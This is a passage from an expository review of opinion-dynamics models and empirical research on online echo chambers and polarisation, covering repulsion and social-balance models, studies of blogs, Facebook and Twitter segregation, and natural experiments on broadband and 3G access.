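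The next simulation added opinion changes unrelated to influence. In each round, every agent had a 10% chance of swapping its opinion for a random one, as happens when an employee leaves and a newcomer with unrelated views takes the job. Clusters formed again, even when all the agents started in agreement. Clusters constantly lose members to random changes, but agents who land between clusters soon drift into one, so losses and gains can balance. When the chance was 50%, influence was too weak to hold any cluster together.

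The type of randomness also matters. If agents' opinions shift by small random amounts instead of being replaced with entirely new ones, whole clusters drift along the scale until they meet and merge, and consensus returns. So a model that became famous for explaining disagreement predicts agreement after one small change to its assumptions, disagreement after a second, and agreement again if the second takes a slightly different form.

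Kurahashi-Nakamura and colleagues also ran a version in which influence weakens as opinions get further apart but in principle never reaches zero, which guarantees eventual consensus. In twenty runs where influence weakened very steeply, agreement took about 30,000 rounds on average. An observer who saw only the first few thousand rounds would reasonably conclude that the camps were permanent.

Nugent, Calatayud Fernández and Gomes (2026), in *Emergent structures in coupled opinion and network dynamics*, obtain lasting clusters of opinion in a model where people who disagree always influence each other a little. Disagreement can also weaken the tie between them. If the network keeps creating new ties, everyone eventually agrees, but if existing ties can fade and no new ones can form, an initially connected network may break up into communities with different opinions. Social media platforms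 both suggest new contacts and make it easy to drop old ones, and the model does not show which effect is stronger in practice.

### Moving away from opponents

In all the models so far, influence either brings people closer or does nothing. Another family of models assumes that it can also push them apart. In a simple version that Flache and colleagues present, a person who meets someone else moves by

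change = *m* × (1 − 2*d*) × (other's opinion − own opinion)

where *d* is the distance between the two as a fraction of the whole scale and *m* sets the speed. If the two are less than half the scale apart, the term in brackets is positive and they attract each other. If they are further apart, it is negative and they repel.

Ann and Ben attract each other because they are 30 points apart, while Ben and Cara, who are 60 apart, repel each other. If *m* is 0.5, a conversation between Ben and Cara moves him from 30 to 24 and her from 90 to 96. Ben then drifts towards Ann and further from Cara. If opinions cannot leave the scale, Cara ends at 100 and Ann and Ben end at 0. Ann, who never met Cara, is back where she began, but Ben has moved from a moderate position to an extreme one.

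| Rule | Ann | Ben | Cara | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 30 | 90 | 1,400 |
| Plain averaging | 38.6 | 38.6 | 38.6 | 0 |
| Half the weight on first opinions | 11.5 | 34.6 | 71.5 | 611 |
| Bounded confidence, limit of 45 | 15 | 15 | 90 | 1,250 |
| Repulsion beyond 50 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 2,222 |

Repulsion is the only rule in the table that leaves the three more spread out than they began. It explains how contact can make a community more divided, which is the harder half of Abelson's puzzle. But the outcome depends heavily on where people start. If Cara had started at 70, she and Ben would have been close enough to attract each other, and the same rule would normally end in agreement.

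Contrary to what averaging suggests, new long-distance ties tend to polarise a network of close-knit groups, because they connect people who are very different. Segregation can prevent this by keeping such people apart. These predictions assume that people shift their opinions away from those they disagree with, and experiments have not consistently found that they do.

Opinions can also split into extreme, opposing camps without repulsion. *Differentiation without Distancing* (Mäs and Flache, 2013) modelled the exchange of one-sided arguments that Sunstein described, in simulated groups of 20 agents who each based their opinion on six arguments at a time. Opposing camps could form only if agents preferred to talk to similar agents, and the camps were more pronounced when agents kept fewer arguments in mind. Talking to an opponent moderated agents' opinions because it supplied arguments for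 the other side.

If a website shows its users mostly people who think as they do, polarisation becomes more likely in the argument model, because users mostly hear reasons for what they already believe. In the repulsion model it becomes less likely, because opponents rarely meet. Flache and colleagues point out this conflict, which is probably the models' most useful contribution to understanding personalised feeds. Predicting whether a one-sided feed will divide its users also requires knowing how people react to opponents, which has to be tested in experiments.

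### What happens when communication widens

Greig (2002), in *The End of Geography*, used Axelrod's model to study the spread of communication by letting agents interact over longer distances. Cultures changed faster and became more homogeneous overall, much as Kincaid and Barnett would have expected. But a limited expansion of communication also encouraged cultural diasporas, groups that share a culture while living apart. Wider communication also made the traits that were most common at the start less likely to dominate.

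Greig changed how far agents could reach but kept communication one to one. On social media, a user typically sends one message to many contacts at once. *Communication in Online Social Networks Fosters Cultural Isolation* (Keijzer, Mäs and Flache, 2018) builds this into a model of Axelrod's type. More diversity survived than with one-to-one communication, and individuals and small groups were more likely to end up with nothing in common with their contacts.

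A small example suggests how this could happen. Dan has two friends and shares only a love of jazz with each of them. If someone talks one friend into preferring folk music, Dan still has jazz in common with the other, and through that friendship he may pick up something new to share with both. If a single post converts both friends at once, Dan loses his only link to each of them. The result comes from many people changing in the same way at the same time, and it doesn't require anyone to be hostile or to avoid disagreement.

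People also choose what to pass on. *The Polarization Paradox* (Campbell, Leister and colleagues, 2025) models a network in which people and political content are each left, centrist or right, and people forward the content that suits them. Depending on the network and the mix of people, the content in circulation may end up entirely centrist or entirely extreme. Drawing conclusions about opinions from this model would require a further assumption about persuasion.

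In most of these models division comes from a lack of contact. Pham, Redner and colleagues (2025), in *Polarisation in increasingly connected societies*, argue that this cannot be the whole explanation if societies have become more connected and more polarised at the same time. Their agents are on the left, in the centre or on the right. When a partisan meets a centrist, the centrist converts with probability *p* and the partisan moves to the centre with the smaller probability 1 − *p*. Partisans also lose interest and return to the centre at a rate *e*, whoever they meet. If everyone can meet everyone, the flows into and out of the centre balance when

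share of centrists = *e* / (2*p* − 1)

When *p* is 0.7 and *e* is 0.1, a quarter of the population is in the centre and the rest are partisans. Polarisation is lower when agents have fewer contacts.

The simulations with fewer contacts began with 45% of the agents on each side and only 10% in the centre. They therefore show that a well-connected population keeps more of an existing division, but they do not show that connection created the division. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that the model does not yet produce quantitative predictions.

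Modellers also disagree on the direction of the effect. In *Social polarization promoted by sparse higher-order interactions*, Pérez-Martínez, Lamata-Otín and colleagues (2025) modelled conversations in groups instead of pairs. When people had few connections, group conversations increased polarisation by limiting contact with dissenting views. When everyone was connected to everyone else, group conversations could reduce polarisation, and larger groups reduced it more.

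### A tipping point in the number of friends

The boldest recent claim that connection itself divides people comes from Thurner, Hofer and Korbel (2025), in *Why more social interactions lead to more polarization in societies*. They combine homophily with social balance, the idea that people are uncomfortable when two of their friends are enemies and comfortable when their friends share an enemy. A similar model by some of the same group, in Pham, Kondor and colleagues (2020), *The effect of social balance on social fragmentation*, shows how this works. It defines the "social stress" in a network as

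stress = −(sum over linked pairs of *J*(*i*, *j*) × *s*(*i*) × *s*(*j*)) − *g* × (sum over triangles of *J*(*i*, *j*) × *J*(*j*, *k*) × *J*(*k*, *i*))

Here *s* is a person's opinion, either 1 or −1, and *J* is 1 for friends and −1 for enemies. The number *g* sets how much balance matters. Take three people who all know each other, and let *g* be 1. If they are all friends and all agree, the stress is −4, the lowest possible. If one of them changes their mind, the stress rises to 0. It returns to −4 if the dissenter gives in, or if the other two both become the dissenter's enemies. The formula gives two friends with a common enemy the same stress as three friends who agree, so it doesn't favour reconciliation over a feud, and the model's predictions depend heavily on that assumption.

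The computer proposes random changes to opinions and relationships. It accepts any change that does not increase stress, and accepts an increase with a probability of e^(−increase/*T*), where *T* measures how erratic people are. This helps explain why people with many friends rarely go against them, since the stress from each disagreement adds up. Leaving triangles aside, going against two friends adds 4 to the stress, and going against five adds 10. If *T* is 4, the computer accepts the first change 37% of the time and the second only 8%.

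*A computational model explains the sudden rise in societal division* (Petrova, 2026) describes the 2025 version of the model, in which each agent takes a yes-or-no stance on several topics. Two linked agents are friends if they agree on most topics and enemies otherwise. When agents have few ties, they form many small groups with different mixtures of views. Past a critical number of ties, the groups suddenly merge into two large camps with opposite views and only hostile relations between them. The camps dissolve only if the number of ties falls far below the level at which they formed.

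The researchers put the critical number at between three and four close ties in *Researchers find possible cause for increasing polarization* (2025), an announcement from their institute, the Complexity Science Hub, while Petrova puts it at about five. If 2% of agents are influencers whose views never change, the split develops gradually instead of suddenly and, according to Petrova, starts at about four and a half close ties.

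Thurner also offers the everyday explanation that someone with two friends will put up with a lot to keep them, while someone with five can more easily accept losing one. This is plausible, but it goes beyond the model, in which every agent is equally sensitive to stress however many friends it has.

The model can explain the rise in polarisation only if the number of close ties passed the critical point at about the same time. Thurner and colleagues combined 30 surveys from Europe and the United States, with more than 57,000 respondents in total, and found that the average number of close friends rose from 2.2 in 2000 to 4.1 in 2024. For polarisation they used Pew Research Center surveys, in which the share of Americans with consistently liberal views rose from 14% to 31% between 1999 and 2017, and the share with consistently conservative views rose from 6% to 16%. They date the jump in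 both friendships and polarisation to between 2008 and 2010, when smartphones and social media were spreading.

The Pew figures in this comparison measure how consistently people take one side across different issues, not how extreme their opinions are. The comparison is also weak evidence for any particular mechanism, because the two series each jump only once, at about the same time. The model reproduces the rise in polarisation without including politics or the economy, but both may still have contributed to it.

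The friendship figures drew the sharper objection. In *More social interactions, more polarization*, published in the same journal in February 2026, the sociologists Völker, Corten and Mollenhorst replied that the evidence "is not there". In *More connections, higher polarization*, Górski, Vaccario and colleagues (2026) also consider the claimed rise in close friendships not fully justified, and they mention a long-running discussion of a "friendship recession", in which people have fewer friends than before.

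The number of close friends people have is hard to measure with surveys. In the 2004 General Social Survey, Americans named about a third fewer people with whom they discussed important matters than in 1985, and the share who named nobody rose from about 10% to 25%. Claude Fischer argued that this drop was probably an artefact, perhaps because the earlier questions had worn respondents out. Thurner and colleagues also used the General Social Survey, among many others. When surveys ask about friendship in different ways and at different points in an interview, those differences may cause a change in the average.

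A cleaner comparison gives the claim some support. *The Persistence of Cross-Cutting Discussion in a Politicized Public Sphere* (Mutz, 2025) compared two almost identical American surveys from before the 1996 and 2020 elections and found that people's networks for discussing politics had grown and included more like-minded members. But the people someone discusses politics with are not necessarily close friends, and two surveys cannot show whether there was a sudden jump around 2008.

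If the number of close friends did not double, the model no longer explains the timing, though its mathematics is unaffected. Górski and colleagues try to preserve the link between connection and polarisation by replacing close friends with acquaintances. Górski told Science in Poland for *Connected but divided* that status matters more in loose relationships, such as that between an influencer and a follower. The team compared about 30 social networks and found that status played a larger role where more ties were weak. According to *Structural balance in complex networks* (2026), a review of this field, the data came from schools, and the networks with more status-driven relationships were also more polarised.

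Górski and colleagues use "polarisation" to mean a pattern of likes and dislikes that divides people into hostile groups, which is closer to affective polarisation than to a difference of opinion. A comparison between schools also cannot show what happens to one society as its members make more acquaintances, because schools with many weak ties may differ from the others in size, age or discipline.

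### Many explanations and few tests

Almost any pattern of opinion now has a model that produces it, and usually several. Flache and colleagues complained in 2017 that the field was accumulating models faster than insight. Hundreds of papers used either Axelrod's model or bounded confidence, and their authors rarely explained the choice or checked whether the other model would have given a different result. Few had compared their assumptions with data in any detail. The models' predictions depend on how far apart two people's opinions must be before the two stop influencing each other or start to push each other away, but as far as Flache and colleagues knew, nobody had measured these distances.

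Fitting models to the overall distribution of opinion does little to show which one is right. When Europeans place themselves on a left-right scale, their answers typically show a high peak in the middle, smaller ones on either side and often another at each end. Averaging could explain the middle peak, bounded confidence the side peaks and repulsion the end peaks. But the end peaks might also reflect how people use rating scales, since film ratings show something similar. No simple version of any one model reproduces the whole pattern.

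Flache and colleagues suggest looking for situations in which the models' predictions differ, and changing the order in which people meet creates one. This order hardly matters under plain averaging but matters a great deal under repulsion, where people who meet opponents first move apart and may stay apart, while people who first talk to those closer to them have smaller differences left by the time they meet the rest. A laboratory experiment can control who talks to whom and when, so it could distinguish the two models without measuring opinions precisely.

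## Do people online mostly meet views like their own?

In his warning, Sunstein assumed that people online would spend their time with others who shared their views. Researchers have since tried to measure whether they do by counting links between blogs, visits to news sites, stories in Facebook feeds, and retweets and replies on Twitter. The results range from almost complete separation to more contact with opponents than with allies, largely because the researchers counted different things.

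### Links between political blogs

A map of more than a thousand American political blogs did much to make this worry vivid. Adamic and Glance (2005) published it in *The Political Blogosphere and the 2004 U.S. Election*, with liberal blogs in blue and conservative ones in red. It shows two dense clusters with few links between them. Of the links from blogs in either camp, 91% led to a blog in the same camp. The camps were almost equal in size, so random links would have stayed within a camp about half the time.

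These links came from the blogs' front pages on one or two days in February 2005, and most were probably in "blogrolls", the lists of favourite blogs in a sidebar. Such lists go out of date, and one blog still had 39 links although its author had retired in December. Adamic and Glance therefore also examined nearly 23,000 posts that 20 leading blogs on each side published around the election. Liberal blogs cited one another 1,511 times and conservative blogs 2,110 times. Another 559 citations, about 13% of the total, were between liberal and conservative blogs.

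Both counts describe bloggers, who were a small and unusually partisan group. During the campaign, only 9% of American internet users read political blogs even "sometimes". Bloggers seldom linked to the other side but often wrote about its candidate, so their readers learned a lot about the other side while seldom hearing from it directly. Conservative bloggers accounted for 59% of the mentions of John Kerry, the Democratic candidate, and liberal bloggers for 53% of the mentions of George W. Bush.

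### The isolation index

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline*, measured what ordinary readers visited. They used 2009 data from comScore, a company that tracks the browsing of a large panel of volunteers and had asked about 12,000 of them for their political outlook. For each of 119 news and opinion sites, they worked out what share of the visitors were conservative, leaving out people who called themselves "middle of the road". A person's "conservative exposure" is the average of these shares over the sites that person visits. Then

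isolation index = average exposure of conservatives − average exposure of liberals

Suppose ten conservatives and ten liberals each visit one of two sites. Eight conservatives and two liberals choose the first, so its audience is 80% conservative, and the second site's audience is 20% conservative. The conservatives' average exposure is (8 × 80 + 2 × 20) / 10 = 68%, and the liberals' is 32%. The index is the difference, 36 percentage points. It would be 0 if everyone used the same site and 100 if conservatives and liberals never shared one.

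For actual online news, conservatives had an average exposure of 60.6% and liberals 53.1%, so the index was 7.5. Someone who read only usatoday.com would have about the same exposure as the average conservative, and someone who read only cnn.com would have about the same as the average liberal. If each visitor to a site met another of its visitors at random, 45% of the meetings would be between a conservative and a liberal, compared with 49% if everyone used a single site.

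The table sets this beside other media and contact in person. It uses the revised values in Gentzkow and Shapiro's *Online Appendix* (2011).

| News source | Index | Contact in person | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast television | 1.8 | Voluntary associations | 14.5 |
| Cable television | 3.3 | Work | 16.8 |
| Magazines | 4.7 | Neighbourhood | 18.7 |
| Local newspapers | 4.8 | Family | 24.3 |
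| Internet | 7.5 | People one trusts | 30.3 |
| National newspapers | 10.4 | People one discusses politics with | 39.4 |

Online news was more divided than most other news but much less divided than people's acquaintances. The figures on the right-hand side of the table are rougher than they look, because most come from a survey that counted only people whom respondents were "pretty certain" were strongly liberal or strongly conservative. Colleagues with mild or unknown views were left out. When Gentzkow and Shapiro instead treated each respondent's acquaintances as in contact with one another, the figure for work dropped to 9.1, not far above the internet's, but the figure for family hardly changed.

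The internet's figure was so low because very few people relied on the most partisan sites, some of which had audiences that were more than 98% conservative. The four largest news sites, which had fairly mixed audiences, received more than half of all visits. People who did go to partisan sites also read other things. Visitors to the radio host Rush Limbaugh's site were more likely than the typical online news reader to have visited nytimes.com. Someone who read nothing but foxnews.com had a more conservative news diet than 99% of users.

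Gentzkow and Shapiro expected this pattern to last, partly because producing news for a narrow point of view is expensive. They wrote that no computer program could turn a story with a liberal slant into a conservative account of the same facts. Large language models can now do that in seconds, so cost is a weaker limit on segregation than it was. Their other reason, that most readers want much the same things from a news story, may still hold.

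People who doubted that echo chambers were common came to rely on the index. A decade later Gentzkow still argued, in SNS's *Social media and political polarization* (2020), that echo chambers were rare and their importance overstated. By then, though, many people were getting their news from a feed instead of going directly to news sites.

### From friends' posts to clicks on Facebook

Adamic had meanwhile moved to Facebook, where she could see what appeared on users' screens. In *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (2015), Bakshy, Messing and Adamic studied 10.1 million American users who stated their politics in their profiles. Over six months from July 2014, they tracked which news stories users' friends shared, which of those the feed displayed, and which ones users clicked. They classified a story as liberal or conservative by the politics of the users who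 shared it.

If the stories had come from random users, about 45% of those reaching liberals and 40% of those reaching conservatives would have been from the other side. Among the stories that friends shared, the figures were 24% for liberals and 35% for conservatives. The feed algorithm then made liberals 8% less likely to see a story from the other side than one from their own, and conservatives 5% less likely. When they did see a story from the other side, liberals were 6% less likely to click on it than on one from their own, and conservatives 17% less likely.

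Bakshy and colleagues concluded that users' own choices limited their exposure to opposing views more than Facebook's algorithm did. The figures support this for conservatives, but for liberals the algorithm had a slightly larger effect than their choices about what to click, and the make-up of their friendships mattered far more than either. Facebook also recommends friends, so it is debatable how much of a friendship network is the user's own choice. The study covered only users who stated their politics on their profile, and Facebook employed and funded the researchers.

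A much larger study by academics and Meta researchers found a more divided platform. *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2023) used aggregated data on 208 million American users during the 2020 election. Ideological segregation was high among the stories users could have seen, higher among those they saw, and higher still among those they engaged with. A substantial part of the political news on Facebook had an exclusively conservative audience, with no equivalent among liberals. That part contained most of the stories that Meta's outside fact-checkers had identified as misinformation.

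An average like the isolation index can easily hide a small, isolated group. If most people read a mixture of views and a minority reads only one side, the index may be modest even though that minority is in an echo chamber by any reasonable definition.

### Whole sites and single stories

Part of the gap between these results and the 2009 figure of 7.5 comes from the unit of measurement. Suppose the two sites in the earlier example are two columns in one online newspaper. Counting visits to the newspaper puts all twenty readers in the same place and gives an index of 0, while counting the readers of each column gives 36. Green, McCabe and colleagues use the term "curation bubbles" for groups of users who share stories that suit them from many outlets, a pattern that measurements of whole sites can hide.

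The index equals the share of the variance in visitors' ideology that lies between outlets, so splitting sites into stories can raise the index but never lower it. If every story had one reader, the index would be 100 regardless of the stories' content. Small audiences also differ by chance, which inflates the index unless researchers correct for it. Without the correction, Gentzkow and Shapiro's figure for people living in the same zip code would have been 41.6 instead of 9.4.

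A higher figure for stories therefore does not prove that people read more slanted material. For example, liberals and conservatives who live in different towns and read only neutral local news would look completely segregated. Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues avoid this problem in *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media* (2025) by scoring the articles themselves. They had raters place more than 4,400 articles on a scale from −3 (very left-wing) to 3 (very right-wing), trained a language model on the ratings, and applied it to about a million news articles that the 100 most visited American outlets published in 2019.

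About 67% of the variation in slant was between articles in the same outlet. On Facebook, the gap between the average slant of what Republicans and Democrats read was 50% larger when each article had its own score than when it was given its outlet's score. This article-level gap was about as wide as the gap between a typical article in the conservative Washington Times and one in the Washington Post, and 2.4 times the gap for news that people reached through search engines. Facebook users' news was therefore considerably more one-sided than site-level studies suggested.

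It is less certain that the algorithm is responsible. Solomon Messing (2023), in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, points out that González-Bailón and colleagues' site-level measures of segregation rise after Facebook ranks the stories, but their story-level measures on average do not. Messing co-wrote the 2015 study and used to work at Facebook, so he is not neutral. But González-Bailón and colleagues warn that site-level measures probably understate segregation, so it would be odd to prefer those measures here.

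Braghieri and colleagues attribute 82% of the gap in slant to what appeared in people's feeds and the rest to what people chose from them. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2015 conclusion, because a feed also reflects the friends people have and the pages they follow. By a rough calculation, feeds that simply passed on what friends shared would produce about 59% of the gap in exposure. Pages, groups and ranking would together account for the rest.

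### Online contacts and neighbours

The claim that people mostly meet their own side online needs a comparison with whom they would meet otherwise. In *The relationship between offline partisan geographical segregation and online partisan segregation*, Brown, Ventura and colleagues (2025) matched nearly a million Twitter accounts to American voter records. For each person, they compared the share of fellow partisans among the accounts the person followed with the share among the 1,000 nearest registered voters.

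For the median Democrat, fellow Democrats made up 66% of the accounts they followed online and 71% of their neighbours. For the median Republican, the shares of fellow Republicans were 51% and 57%. Only Republicans over 60 generally had a more one-sided circle online than among their neighbours. Some users were in something like an echo chamber, since at the 90th percentile more than 80% of the accounts people followed belonged to their own side.

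Republicans in the most densely populated areas and Democrats in the most sparsely populated ones were also exceptions. They tend to be outnumbered where they live, and they had more of their own side online than in their neighbourhoods. This is consistent with Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson's model, as wider access let them find like-minded people who were scarce locally.

The differences are small, and the two shares do not measure quite the same thing. Brown and colleagues inferred the politics of a followed account from the politicians it followed, whereas the data on neighbours' politics came from party registration or an estimate. People may also follow an account without seeing its posts, or live beside someone for years without discussing politics.

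### Hostile contact

Counts of follows, links and replies measure contact between users, but they don't show whether that contact was friendly. In *Echo Chambers Are Defined by Conflict, Not Isolation*, Keuchenius, Törnberg and Uitermark (2026) argue that earlier studies of Twitter contradicted each other because they left this out. They collected more than 400,000 Dutch tweets from December 2017 to May 2019 about Zwarte Piet ("Black Pete"), a figure in the Dutch Sinterklaas festival whom white people play in blackface. Opponents consider the character racist, and supporters see the criticism as an attack on a tradition.

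Keuchenius and colleagues found that only 3.5% of connections between users who retweeted each other linked people on opposing sides, compared with 64.5% of connections between users who mentioned each other by name. People usually retweet what they agree with, so researchers who counted retweets had tended to find echo chambers. Those who counted mentions had tended to find lively exchange across party lines, and some concluded that echo chambers were a myth. Each group had accurately described part of the same behaviour.

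Sorting the connections into friendly and hostile ones resolves the contradiction. Hostile connections made up 81.6% of those between the two camps, while 96.6% of connections within each camp were friendly. The camps were in constant contact, but much of it was abuse or criticism. A minority of users did most of this. A third of Zwarte Piet's supporters had at least one hostile connection to another user, compared with 18% of opponents, and a small group of very active supporters accounted for a large part of the hostile connections.

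The exact percentages may not be reliable. Four Dutch speakers labelled about 6,000 mentions by hand, and a computer program learned from their labels. Their agreement on whether a mention was friendly, hostile or unclear was only 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The program also used each user's side as an input, so it may have been biased towards labelling mentions between camps as hostile. Every retweet counted as friendly, so some of the friendliness measured within camps comes from the method itself. In an earlier hand count of tweets across party lines in Canada, which Keuchenius and colleagues cite, roughly half were hostile.

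The general point holds despite these problems, since retweets and mentions plainly show different patterns. But one Dutch controversy cannot establish how common this is. Zwarte Piet is a two-sided question that people feel strongly about, and the keyword search missed whatever the same people said to each other about other subjects. The hostile tweets also cannot confirm the paper's suggestion that conflict drove the two sides apart, because the people who wrote them may already have disliked each other.

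Even the studies from 2025 and 2026 describe platforms as they were some years earlier. Braghieri and colleagues used data from 2019, and Brown and colleagues collected their lists of followed accounts in February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought Twitter and before he renamed it X. Such lists would be a poor guide to what people see on a service like TikTok, where the main feed mostly shows videos from accounts the user does not follow.

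### Exposure and belief

None of these measurements compares people's opinions before and after reading. Gentzkow and Shapiro acknowledged this limit of their index and added that people with different politics may interpret the same information differently. Two readers of the same story could therefore move further apart even with an isolation index of 0. Conversely, a person may read one side's news for years because of convictions they already held, without it changing their opinions. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested whether like-minded content polarises people by reducing it in their Facebook feeds, and reported the result in their title, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*.

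## Did the spread of the internet make societies more polarised?

If the internet made societies more polarised, polarisation should have risen after people went online, and risen most among the people and places that used the internet most. Researchers have tested both predictions, and their results depend partly on which kind of polarisation they measured.

### What has risen, and since when

Polarisation has risen most clearly in how coldly Americans feel towards the other party. The average party supporter rated their own party 27.4 points above the other on the feeling thermometer in 1978, and 56.3 points above it in 2020 (Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, 2024). The gap grew by about 3 points per decade before 2000 and by about 9 per decade afterwards. Over the whole period, ratings of the other party fell by 6.2 points per decade, slightly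 more than the gap grew, so the rise came entirely from growing dislike of the other party.

Researchers long disagreed about whether Americans' opinions had also moved apart. *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering* (Young, Ackland and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers to 14 questions about policy and values in the American National Election Studies, a long-running election survey, from 1988 to 2024. For each survey year, a computer program divided respondents into two groups by how similar their opinions were, ignoring which party they supported. The average distance between the two groups, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.22 to 0.36, an increase of 64%. Nearly all the increase came between 2008 and 2020, and the distance fell slightly by 2024.

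This distance can grow without any single question becoming more divisive. Suppose four people each give a different combination of answers to two yes-or-no questions. If the program groups them into pairs by similarity, the two pairs will differ completely on one question and, on average, not at all on the other, so the average distance is 0.5. If two people instead say yes to both questions and two say no to both, the distance is 1, although each question still divides the four people evenly. Similarly, the left-leaning and right-leaning groups held much the same views on abortion in 1988, but now restrictive views on abortion usually go with right-leaning views on other subjects.

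Repackaging alone would also have made each group more uniform, as it does in the example. Young and colleagues found that disagreement within the groups hardly changed, which suggests that the overall spread of opinion grew too. The left-leaning group moved left more than ten times as fast as the right-leaning group moved right, so Americans moved left on average while also moving apart. Sorting also increased, as a growing share of each group identified with the party that matched its views.

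Smartphones and social media also spread in the years after 2008, which makes the internet a plausible cause. But the financial crisis and Barack Obama's presidency fell in the same period, so we cannot identify the cause from the timing alone.

### Older Americans and the internet

One way to separate these explanations is to compare heavy internet users with people who hardly used it. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017), in *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization*, did this by comparing age groups in the same election survey from 1996 to 2016. Their index combines eight measures of polarisation, including the thermometer gap, how consistently people take one side across issues, and whether they vote for the same party for president and the House of Representatives. Most of the eight capture affective polarisation or sorting, so the index is a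 poor measure of how spread out opinions are.

The index rose by 28% over the 20 years, and the rise was twice as large among people aged 65 and over as among those aged 18 to 39, according to a Cato Institute brief by Boxell and his colleagues (2017). Seven of the eight measures rose more in the older group. The thermometer gap grew three times as fast in the older group as in the younger one, according to Brown University's *Web use does not account for the rapid growth in political polarization* (2017). Yet fewer than 40% of the older group got information about the 2016 campaign online, compared with more than 75% of the younger group. The researchers found much the same pattern when they compared people by predicted internet access, which took education and race into account as well as age.

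People over 65 used social media at about a third of the rate of young adults, but their polarisation rose twice as much. If people's own use of social media had caused the whole rise in both groups, its effect per user would have to be about six times as strong among the old as among the young. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the time people spend online polarises them to a similar extent at every age.

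The comparison is less convincing for internet access in general than for social media. An earlier version of the study, *Is the Internet Causing Political Polarization?* (2017), covered 1996 to 2012 and found an even sharper contrast between age groups. The index rose by 0.38 among people aged 75 and over and by only 0.05 among those under 40. Older people always had less internet access, but a rise in polarisation should be compared with a rise in access, which was similar across age groups until 2008 and larger among older people after that. Social media barely existed in 1996, so young people's higher use of it clearly reflects a larger increase.

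The main reply is that polarisation can spread to people who are not online. Young adults who become more partisan on social media may influence their parents. Politicians and broadcasters may also take more extreme positions in response to what happens online, and these positions reach people offline. If such spillovers raised polarisation equally in every age group, comparing the groups would not reveal them. Boxell and his co-authors raised this possibility in their Cato Institute brief, but thought the spillovers would have to be quite large compared with the direct effect for the internet to be the main cause. Equal spillovers would also not explain why polarisation rose faster among older people.

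### Places that got access sooner

People who buy a faster connection may already differ politically from people who don't. Lelkes, Sood and Iyengar (2017), in *The Hostile Audience*, therefore looked for differences in access that had nothing to do with politics. American states have different laws on how much towns can charge companies for laying cables under public land, and more companies offered broadband where the laws were lenient. If the laws affected partisan hostility only through broadband, then broadband caused any extra hostility in the lenient states.

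The researchers combined these laws with surveys from the 2004 and 2008 elections, which asked people to rate the two presidential candidates. They converted the difference between the ratings into a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is the strongest possible preference for one's own candidate. If every state had adopted the most lenient laws, the average score would have risen from 0.65 to about 0.67, an increase of roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. Going from the county with the fewest broadband providers to the one with the most would add about 0.07 to the score. When the researchers also used differences in terrain, which affect the cost of laying cables, this estimate fell to 0.04.

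Lelkes and colleagues calculate that the growth of broadband added about 0.03 to the score between 2000 and 2008. Yet the score fell by about 0.06 overall between the two elections, probably because the candidates and some of the questions had changed. Broadband therefore seems to have had a real but modest effect on the score. The design relies on only 48 states, so a few unusual ones could distort the result. The researchers did check that the laws were unrelated to a state's ideology, income or education, or to its level of partisan hostility in 2000.

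A larger study, Melnikov's *Mobile Internet and Political Polarization* (2023), uses the arrival of 3G, the first mobile network that let people browse the internet comfortably on a phone. Melnikov linked coverage maps to Gallup interviews with about 1.77 million Americans between 2008 and 2017. He then compared changes in places that had just received 3G with changes over the same period in places that did not yet have it.

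After 3G arrived, political opinion in Democratic and Republican areas moved further apart. People in Democratic areas became more likely to call themselves liberal, and people in strongly Republican areas became more likely to call themselves conservative. Their views on abortion, gay marriage, health care and immigration also moved in opposite directions. In House elections, full 3G coverage raised the Republican share of the vote by 4.5 percentage points in Republican-leaning counties and lowered it by 2.6 points in Democratic-leaning ones.

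Two checks support the idea that the internet caused these changes. Views did not start to shift before 3G coverage arrived, and the older 2G network, which allowed calls and texts but not browsing, had no effect. But the results for Republican areas are less secure. When Melnikov followed Republican-voting counties year by year, their residents' views hardly changed at first and later became more liberal. Melnikov suggests that 3G made people there more conservative while Democrats controlled the government and less conservative once Donald Trump was president. Some of the apparent polarisation may therefore have been a reaction against whoever was in power.

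Melnikov also found that 3G polarised mainly older voters. This could reconcile the study with the comparison by age, since Boxell and his co-authors had allowed that the internet might affect older people much more strongly. Fewer older people were online, but those who were may have reacted more.

Similar studies outside the United States have mostly not measured polarisation. Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2021), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, found that mobile internet lowered approval of governments across 116 countries, but only where the internet was uncensored. *Mobile Internet and the Rise of Communitarian Politics* found that mobile internet increased support for parties that campaign on nationalism and dislike of minorities in 20 European countries. Both findings are shifts in average opinion, which can happen without a change in the spread of opinion.

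Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues surveyed the wider literature in *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media*. Most correlational studies linked heavier use of digital media to more polarisation, and the causal studies mostly found the same, at least for established democracies. Some of the causal evidence comes from experiments that changed what people saw online or had them leave a platform. The review shows the usual direction of the results, but it combines several kinds of polarisation, and counting studies doesn't measure the size of the effect.

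### Twelve countries over forty years

The internet reached all rich countries at roughly the same time, so if it were the main cause of polarisation, they should have polarised together. Boxell and colleagues tested this by combining 149 surveys from twelve countries. The table shows how quickly the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and towards other parties changed, in thermometer points per decade.

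| Country | Whole period | Before 2000 | After 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.6 | 2.8 | 9.3 |
| Switzerland | 5.1 | 6.8 | 0.4 |
| France | 2.6 | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| Denmark | 2.1 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Canada | 1.5 | −0.1 | 4.7 |
| New Zealand | 1.4 | −2.7 | 3.4 |
| Japan | −0.3 | −2.3 | 6.6 |
| Australia | −0.5 | −4.7 | 0.5 |
| Britain | −1.1 | −2.0 | −0.1 |
| Norway | −1.5 | −3.0 | 0.4 |
| Sweden | −3.0 | −5.3 | 3.4 |
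| Germany | −3.7 | −4.6 | −2.4 |

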